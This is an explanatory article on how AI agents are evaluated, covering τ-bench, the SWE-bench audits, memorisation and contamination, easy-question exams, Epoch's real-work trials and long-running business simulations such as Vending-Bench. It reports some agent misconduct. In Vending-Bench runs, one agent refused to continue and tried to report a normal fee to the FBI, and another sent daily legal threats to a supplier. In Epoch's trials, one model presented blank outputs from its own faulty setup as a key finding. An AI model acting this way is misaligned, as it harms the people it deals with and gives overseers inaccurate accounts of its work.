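# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks with real outcomes and public logs

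## What is an agent evaluation made of, and how does it differ from a set of questions?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that plans and acts through tools over many steps to reach a goal. The tools may let it search the web, edit files, run code or change records in a company's database. An agent evaluation is a test in which evaluators give an agent a task, let it act, and score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores shape decisions about releasing, funding and deploying agents.

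Evaluators usually tested earlier language models with a set of questions. They sent a prompt, the model returned a response, and a rule marked it right or wrong. A *static benchmark* still works this way. It is a fixed set of questions with fixed answers, and the model answers each one without acting on anything. As models became more capable, evaluators increasingly used tests that run over many turns, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An *agentic benchmark* is a set of tasks in which an agent acts in an environment and software grades the result.

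### One task, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 50 customer service tasks at a simulated airline. In one example, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy does not allow that, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one instead.

An agent is built around a *model*, which takes in text and produces text but cannot look up a reservation on its own. The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn the model into an agent. For the flight task, the scaffold can be simple. It gives the model the airline's policy and descriptions of 13 tools, six of which can alter the database, and then runs a loop. At each step, the model produces either a message to the customer or a single tool call. The scaffold passes this on and returns the reply to the model as new text.

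The *environment* is everything the agent can observe and change during the task. In τ-bench, it consists of a database and a customer. The database holds invented records of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the same call on the same records always gives the same result. The customer is a second language model that follows an instruction the agent never sees. The instruction specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they would prefer if they cannot have it. The customer's wording varies between attempts even when the instruction stays the same.

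A *run* is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. In this run, the agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, reads the booking and finds a basic economy ticket. The tool that changes flights would still work on this ticket, because the software does not enforce the rule against changing it, so the agent has to apply the rule itself. A customer can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, but only on narrower grounds after that. The agent therefore has to compare the booking time with the current time, which the policy document gives as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Suppose the customer booked that morning. The agent lists the details of the cancellation and the new booking, waits for an explicit yes, and makes the two tool calls. The simulated customer then issues a stop signal, which ends the run.

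The *grader* is the test code, rule, model or person that turns a finished run into a score. τ-bench uses code. It compares the final database with the one final database that the task's authors recorded as correct. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund, and the code then searches the agent's messages for the figure. The score is the product of the two marks:

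score = (database matches) × (required information given)

Each mark is 0 or 1, and a 0 on either one makes the whole score 0. The agent gets no credit for saying that it has done the job. Anthropic likewise defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight.

The *harness* is the software that hosts the agent, runs the task, records the run and calls the grader. The *log* is the full record of the run, from inputs to grading. These terms vary between sources. Anthropic's guide calls a run a "trial", a log a "transcript" and a scaffold an "agent harness". The last term is easily confused with the harness that runs the test.

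An evaluator can change one part and hold the others fixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, reports results for 14 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, all in the same scaffold. Each row of the results rightly lists both the scaffold and the model, because the same model with other prompts or tools is a different agent and may well earn a different score. The tasks also change. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has put a broad set of corrections to the original tasks into a later version, τ³-bench, which Barres, the lead author of the version in between, dates to March 2026.

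### The same task as a question

A multiple-choice question could test the same rule. A customer booked a basic economy ticket this morning and now wants a different flight. Should the agent (A) change the flight, (B) cancel the booking and make a new one, (C) refuse and end the conversation, or (D) transfer the customer to a human? The model returns "B", and a program compares the letter with the answer key. The letter is the only behaviour the test records, so a correct guess, which has a one in four chance, gets the same score as an answer worked out from the policy.

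Even a "B" that the model reached by reasoning shows only that it can apply the rule when given the relevant facts. The agent in τ-bench had to find out the ticket class and booking time without being told that either mattered. It also had to obtain the confirmation, enter the right passenger and payment details, and keep track of what the customer had asked for several messages earlier. Mistakes in such a task can affect later steps, which doesn't happen between separate questions. For example, misreading a flight number can lead to a wrong booking and then a wrong charge.

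A test that provides this extra information is much harder to build. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two reasons. An agentic test needs a working environment and working tools as well as a task description, and any of these can be faulty. The agent also produces a changed database, a piece of code or a written reply, so the designers have to invent a way to check it.

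τ-bench shows how much labour can go into a single correct answer. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, let a trial agent attempt the task, read the conversation, and tightened the instruction, repeating this until they believed that only one final database could count as right. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name one card in one run and a different card in the next. An agent that did exactly as the customer asked could then fail. A question with four printed options never has this problem.

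### Five levels and five dimensions

There are several intermediate forms between a single question and a task in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, arrange them along a gradient of five levels:

1. Single-turn questions and answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects, is the familiar case.
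2. Open-ended chat. In WildBench the model writes free-form replies to requests that real users have made.
3. Agent benchmarks that look only at the outcome. In SWE-bench an agent receives a bug report from a real software project and writes a repair, and test code accepts or rejects it. τ-bench, with its database comparison, fits here too.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. The tasks are still predefined and the environment is still closed off, but evaluators also examine how the agent succeeded or failed. The measurements of "time horizon" by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, are an example.
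5. Open-world evaluations. These consist of one or a few long, messy, realistic tasks, usually in a live setting, and evaluators judge them mainly by reading the logs closely.

Each step up the gradient takes more labour and gives up some standardisation. The reason to accept this is clearest at the bottom, with multiple-choice questions. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues observe that such questions are easy to grade but that people rarely ask a language model to answer them.

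The level depends on both the task and how people administer it. GDPval, a collection of long professional assignments from OpenAI, uses human experts as graders, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes scores for a version called GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader and works much like an outcome-only benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations along five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the flight task and to CRUX #1, the first in the group's series of open-world evaluations. In CRUX #1, an agent has to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store.

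| Dimension | Flight change in τ-bench | CRUX #1 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Invented airline, simulated customer | Apple's live submission system and its reviewers |
| Complexity and duration | One conversation | Many dependent steps, from writing code to passing review, over ten days |
| Number of tasks | One of 50 | One |
| Human intervention | None | People may clear obstacles that lie outside the ability under test, and they record each case |
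| Method of judging | Code compares two databases | Researchers analyse the log, besides checking whether the app was published |

No single row determines whether a project is an open-world evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues count a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run), even though it took place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, because it was one very long task, people could step in, and the assessment was qualitative. Live use alone is not enough to make a project an evaluation. Anthropic set agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser mainly to fix them, and Kapoor and colleagues treat such work as an evaluation only if somebody documents the agent's part in it systematically and publicly.

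### Long-running, scored by real outcomes, publicly logged

CRUX #1 runs for days, its main criterion of success is a decision by Apple, and its full log is public. These properties are separate, and an evaluation can have any one of them without the other two.

An evaluation is *long-running* when the agent has to keep working through many steps that depend on earlier ones. There is no agreed threshold, but Kapoor and colleagues think in terms of tasks that would take a person days or weeks. Their survey includes a run of about 25 hours in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex built a design tool. According to the survey, only its own authors reported on that run, with no independent evaluation and no live demonstration. The run was long, but so far as the survey records, outsiders have neither an external result nor a log to judge it by.

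An evaluation uses *real outcomes* when its score depends on what the agent's actions caused outside the test, such as a sale or a reviewer's approval. In the flight task, the grader checks a result and ignores the agent's claims, but the outcome isn't real because the airline does not exist. Companies get real outcomes from A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. Anthropic uses these tests, among other signals, to improve its coding agent, Claude Code. An airline could send half of its customer chats to a new agent and count how many customers have to call back. But each chat would last only a few minutes, and the airline would have good reason to keep the records private.

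An evaluation is *publicly logged* when anyone can read the logs of its runs and see how the agent arrived at its score. A benchmark can publish every task and answer without being publicly logged, if a company keeps the agents' logs private. Kirgis and colleagues report that the SWE-bench leaderboard has begun to release logs alongside scores. SWE-bench takes its bug reports from real projects, but the agent repairs a copy of the code, tests grade the repair, and nobody uses it. A typical task is also a single repair, which is short compared with building a compiler.

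### Validity and contamination

The *construct* is the ability that a test's designers want to measure. For the flight task, it is something like dependable customer service under a set of rules. *Internal validity* is how well the score reflects that ability. If the airline's database has the wrong date of birth for a passenger, a capable agent may fail and get a low score that misrepresents its ability. *External validity* is how well the measured ability carries over to actual use. An agent might handle simulated customers well because they accept a refusal, but give in to real customers who plead and insist.

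The line between internal and external validity depends on what the evaluators claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack test that limits how much text the agent may process so tightly that it has to stop before it finishes. If the evaluators say they are measuring the agent's general capacity for such attacks, the limit damages internal validity. If they say only that they measured this model, in this scaffold, under this limit, the score is accurate, but its external validity is in doubt because an attacker with more money would not face the same limit.

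Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a rigorous agentic test, which together spell out most of what internal validity requires. They can be written as a chain of equivalences:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the grader reports success

*Task validity*, the left-hand link, means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. τ-bench includes requests that a good agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then end up unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing can pass without understanding the airline's rules. Task validity also fails when a broken tool makes a task impossible even for agents that have the ability.

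*Outcome validity*, the right-hand link, means that a run passes the grader if and only if the agent did the task. In a programming test, a repair can pass every check without fixing the bug if no check covers the case that triggers it. The flight task has a similar gap, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that rebooks the customer without waiting for a yes breaks the policy but still scores 1, because the final state of the database is correct.

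*Contamination* means that the agent has had access to test material, either in training or by finding it during the run. Yao and colleagues put τ-bench's code and data online, so a model trained on those files might reproduce a booking from memory. Kapoor and colleagues point out that close paraphrases of the test tasks can have a similar effect. An agent with internet access can also look up a published walkthrough of the puzzle it is solving. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and treats exploiting gaps in the scoring software as a separate problem. A grader that works perfectly can still pass a contaminated run, because the answer is correct and doesn't show where the agent got it.

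## What can fixed benchmarks still tell us, and where do they mislead?

Static and agentic benchmarks differ in what the model has to do, but both use a list of tasks that their designers fixed in advance. This has practical advantages over a single long task. Software usually does the grading, so extra attempts take little work and evaluators can run hundreds of tasks. They can also give every model the same tasks under the same limits, which makes a ranking possible. Researchers also get a shared target. Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for longer and messier tests, cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared targets are the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning.

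A benchmark score that is easy to obtain and compare can still overstate or understate the ability it is meant to measure.

### Why scores run too high or too low

The main reason to expect inflated scores is Kapoor and colleagues' argument that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for a developer to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a task description, an environment and a grader, which are also the parts of an agentic benchmark. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Developers don't have to train on the test tasks themselves. To raise a score on τ-bench, they might only need to invent a few more airlines with their own databases and booking rules, and train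 on those.

This argument shows that a score can rise without the wider ability improving, but not that this has happened in any given case. A model that has practised on a thousand invented airlines may well have become better at customer service in general. Evaluators can only find out by testing it on work that doesn't resemble the practice. The harm is clearer in some cases, such as a multiple-choice medical exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The exam rewards a model for always guessing, but a doctor consulting it would often be better served by "I don't know".

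Scores can also be too low. A capable agent may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. In one long evaluation, a person can step in and solve the puzzle, but nobody can do that across hundreds of tasks. Designers also keep tasks and budgets small because large tasks are expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on the project in which agents wrote a C compiler, and a benchmark with several hundred tasks of that size would be unaffordable.

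Benchmark designers sometimes set limits badly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations and interior designs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that agents at first had one hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average. The best score was still only 4% after the designers extended the limit and installed more software, so the short limit does not explain much of the result.

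### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has had both kinds of error. Its bug reports come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the project's own fix, but not the tests. Its fix has to pass every test. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the rest already passed and should still pass.

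Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion that the bug report leaves out, so a correct repair can fail because it differs from the original. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks where this could happen. Three engineers examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer measures progress. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these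 problems had material flaws.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the repair. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description. The original repair for one such task fixed three separate bugs, and the tests check all three, although the description mentions only one.

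OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% applies only to that group, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score roughly 84%, so the best models, at 80.9%, were already near the practical ceiling. Because of how the problems were chosen, the audit was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests so lenient that a bad repair passes.

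Some models nevertheless passed tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, but the task description does not state this explicitly. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

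OpenAI then tested for such memorization systematically. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only the ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the material, but the test didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

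The two faults make each other worse. If a task's tests require a detail that its description omits, a model that has memorized the original fix passes where a model working only from the description fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than more programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks drawn from both public and private code. The same questioning had found less frequent and less severe memorization there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

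That recommendation did not last. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then had two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

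The review with agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The reviewers again found overly strict tests, missing requirements and prompts that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. This time they also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could catch faults in the rest.

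If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model with the top score of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. Lenient tests could explain 4.1 of those points by the agents' count. The rest must come from tasks where luck, a good guess or memory let the model meet a requirement that the prompt left out or contradicted, or from tasks that the reviewers wrongly called broken. The engineers' higher figures leave a similar gap.

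OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and advised developers to examine results on it carefully. It now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks for testing models, because material from old projects was never meant to form self-contained tasks. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since its own models compete on these tests, but anyone can check the published examples against the public code. Kapoor and colleagues observe that updating a benchmark can take months, and that evaluators must rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

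Other benchmarks have aged as quickly. ARC-AGI, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizon test all received successors within two years. The research group Epoch AI built a test on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. They add that Epoch, in its latest reviews of eight benchmarks, verified one, called three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

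### What very easy questions can show

Much of the trouble with SWE-bench arises because it is hard to write a fair test for a complicated repair. By contrast, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a static benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

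Writing sound questions was hard even at this level. The team at Google started with 315 families and dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people solved the original question. They then audited the rest and dropped another 115, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key or similar defects.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues wanted to compare what a model can do at least once with what it does every time, and they used two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If a model gets c answers right out of n, the estimates are

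pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a model that answers a question correctly five times out of six. Its accuracy on one try is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six answers include a correct one. Its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. For a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 of the four questions, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

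| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Whole family, 16 answers, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on one try and average 86% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 points on whole families. A company that wants to automate a routine step would care about the larger gap.

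Inconsistent answers explain only part of the drop, though. Repeating a question lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points. Most of its errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, and each of these makes it fail a whole family of questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model never gets right and half to answers that vary between tries.

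The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on one try, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times. The team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

The exam is much better at locating a weakness. About 73% of the wrong answers come from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on vision, so extra reasoning does little to improve its performance on vision tasks. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models had hardly any trouble with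 the other three questions.

A long task could not have produced these findings. An agent that fails to publish an app may have misread a screenshot, lost a password or run into a fault in its scaffold, and researchers can't tell which from one run, without changing a single detail and trying again. Repeated runs would also cost too much. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their one run of CRUX #1, and at that price the 3,264 answers that Kelly and colleagues collected from each model would have cost over $3 million per model. But an agent on a long task can notice that it has miscounted and count again. The exam stops at the first answer, so it doesn't show how often such a slip would ruin a larger piece of work.

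### Do benchmark scores predict success at real work?

In a February 2026 Epoch AI report, Brand and Burnham reviewed three benchmarks of paid office and creative work. They expect agents to become more useful as scores rise, but more for isolated assignments than for whole jobs. The benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the agent never has to ask a client what they meant. Scores also depend heavily on which work a benchmark includes. At the time, the best results were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents (which covers banking, consulting and law) and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

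Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen, as general benchmark progress would suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. The score is the share of projects in which human judges found the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Better scaffolds arrived with the newer models and may explain part of the rise.

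Epoch has run a more direct test on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

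The 65% figure can hide a serious failure. GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment on other models with too low a limit on text length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. That mistake made the experiment worthless, however many other criteria the write-up met.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Mantell and Stewart, it put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, yet the two were roughly tied on Epoch's own tasks. A single index also averages over fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which uses an earlier version of the figures, puts Astra two points ahead overall but three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The overall ranking would mislead a buyer who wants a model for programming.

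In November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried newer models on six real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which hold the top places on the index. With so few models and tasks, and only one employer, these tests can neither establish nor rule out a correlation between benchmark scores and performance on real work. They do show that even the models with the highest benchmark scores in late 2026 were not good enough for this employer to hand over the work.

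AA-Briefcase, a larger set of 91 tasks from Artificial Analysis, produced a similar result. The tasks are part of projects that would take weeks, with the facts scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

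Even the order of the models may not carry over to new tasks of the same type. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, compares scores on the public GDPval tasks with scores on its own unpublished extension. Of the five models it lists, Claude Fable 5 is last on the public tasks, with 78.6%, and first on the unpublished ones, with 65.3%. Grok 4.6 falls from first place, at 86.0%, to third, at 61.8%. The general drop might only mean that the new tasks are harder, but difficulty alone does not readily explain the change in order. Some developers may have trained more closely on the public tasks than others, which would produce such a change. However, these are a vendor's figures for its own product, and a different mix of work could also have changed the order.

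Epoch's experience suggests a more modest use for such tests, which is checking whether a model can do a particular task. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

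## How is a long-running test environment built?

To test an agent on work that continues day after day, such as running a business, evaluators need an environment that keeps going after each action and carries its effects forward. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes one built around a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and has also let some of them run real shops. They wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal over a long time. Ordering drinks and setting prices are easy steps, so an agent that fails at this business probably fails because it has to keep going for months.

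### What persists, and what the agent can do

The environment tracks the bank balance, the goods in storage, the vending machine's contents and prices, and any orders on their way. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine, which has 12 slots. Nothing resets between days, so money the agent spends on unpopular snacks isn't available for its next order.

The agent has tools for anything a person could do from a desk, such as reading and sending email, searching the web and checking the balance. For physical work it has to instruct a second agent, which stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. The two can misunderstand each other, as an agent and a human helper could. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked the second agent what it had done, while other models mostly gave an order and didn't follow up.

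Every tool call also moves a simulated clock forward, by between five minutes and five hours. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a clock to make gathering information take up working time. Its agent runs up to four online shops for a simulated year and has 600 minutes in each working day. Looking up the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and sending a message takes 30, whether it goes to one supplier or ten. An agent that checks its balance, its warehouse and one shop every morning spends more than 18 working days a year on these checks.

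### When consequences appear

To get stock in Vending-Bench, the agent searches for popular products, finds wholesalers and emails them. Replies arrive the next day. The agent then sends an order with the products, quantities, delivery address and account number, and the goods reach its storage a few days later. Customers can't buy them until the agent has them moved to the machine. Each morning, the agent learns what customers bought the day before.

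Designers can make this delay much longer. In Shi, Tao and colleagues' *MerchantBench* (2026), an agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and chooses its range from 98,843 real products. The shop holds no stock. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further wait. Refunds, bad reviews and fines also come later. A poor product can look successful at first because the agent sees the orders before the returns. To learn from a refund, the agent has to trace it to a product it chose earlier and remove that product. In representative runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 did so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected products on sale.

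Delays in receiving payment add their own difficulty. In one E-Commerce Bench example, the first cash from an order of 40 items arrives 16 days after the agent pays for them. The environment ends the run if the bank balance is negative for ten days in a row, so an agent can go bankrupt even if it sells everything at a profit.

### Who else acts

Customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula. For each product, the language model GPT-4o supplies a typical price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the typical one cuts sales by about 20%. The environment then calculates:

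expected sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety

The variety factor rewards a good range of products and penalises an excessive one. The environment adds random noise, rounds the result and limits it to the number of items in the machine.

Suppliers are harder to model with a formula because the agent can write anything to them. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, the environment looks up information about that company, and GPT-4o uses it to write a reply.

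The basic version has no rivals. A variant called Vending-Bench Arena places several agents' machines at the same location, where they can undercut each other or trade. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made an average of $14,428 alone but $10,530 against the other two models. Rivals make the setting more realistic, but an agent's score then depends on which rivals it faces, so scores against different rivals aren't directly comparable.

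### Budgets, endings and memory

A run of the first version ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Many of those tokens are repeats, because the scaffold resends the model's recent history at every step.

The scaffold sends the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent loses anything older unless it has saved it in a notepad, a store of labelled entries or a database that it can search by meaning. An agent may still use these tools badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

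Fan and colleagues give every model the same context window of 128,000 tokens. When the history reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed 60,000. They tell the agent this rule and let it keep up to 20 notes outside the window. A shared limit makes the comparison more even, but it removes the advantage of models that can handle more text. Shi and colleagues instead have each model summarise its own history, so a model's score partly depends on how well it summarises.

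### How the first agents did

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person, with no prior knowledge of the task, play for five hours through a chat interface. They scored by net worth, which is cash (including any still in the machine) plus unsold goods at the price paid for them.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
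| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The averages don't show how much runs of the same model differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, but its shortest run ended after about 18 simulated days. In that run, the agent couldn't stock the machine because it wrongly thought an order had arrived. It declared the business closed, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft, tried to report it to the FBI, and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku once checked its storage before a delivery came and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day, shortening the deadline it gave from 30 days to one second.

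These failures usually began when a confirmation email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods might come later in the day. A person would wait or check again, but the agents treated the missing goods as a crisis and acted on that belief for the rest of the run.

The scoring also had weaknesses. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the starting $500, so unsold stock made up much of their net worth. Because runs were limited by messages rather than days, an agent that stopped early in simulated time avoided most of the fees. Sonnet's worst run ended $24 below the starting money, well above the average for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had sold 258 items.

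### Why length is a separate difficulty

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999 and can never repair an error. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.999^n, which is 98.0% for 20 steps and 13.5% for 2,000.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs some share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. If the error rate per step is e, the chance of success becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

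With an error rate of e = 0.001 per step and a repair rate of r = 0.9, the agent completes a 2,000-step task 81.9% of the time. An agent that could not repair its errors would have to make a tenth as many to match this. On a 20-step task, the agent that repairs errors would succeed 99.8% of the time, and an agent with the same error rate but no ability to repair would succeed 98.0% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect in a test made of short tasks.

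In a business, an error usually costs some money without ending the run, so the result depends on how long the agent stays off course. If it goes off course with probability e at each step and gets back on course with probability q, it spends about q/(e + q) of a long run on course. With e = 0.001 again, an agent that needs 100 steps on average to recover is on course 91% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 steps is on course only half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered slowly in one Vending-Bench run. It declared at message 245 that the business had failed, and didn't work out that its products had been delivered until around message 1,081. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

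Both formulas assume that one error does not make the next more likely, which is too favorable to these agents. An agent that writes a passing error in its notes can even keep acting on it long afterward. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered when the run would end and, with 83 days left, stopped filling empty places in its shop. It noticed the mistake only after the supposed last day had passed.

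The best combination of model and scaffold in MerchantBench finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no experience of running an online shop averaged 217,610, so the best agent reached 27.3% of the human result. A simple program that checked the shop daily and replaced inactive products made 24,480 yuan, outperforming six of the 16 combinations. Such a baseline takes little work to add and shows how much of a score requires no planning.

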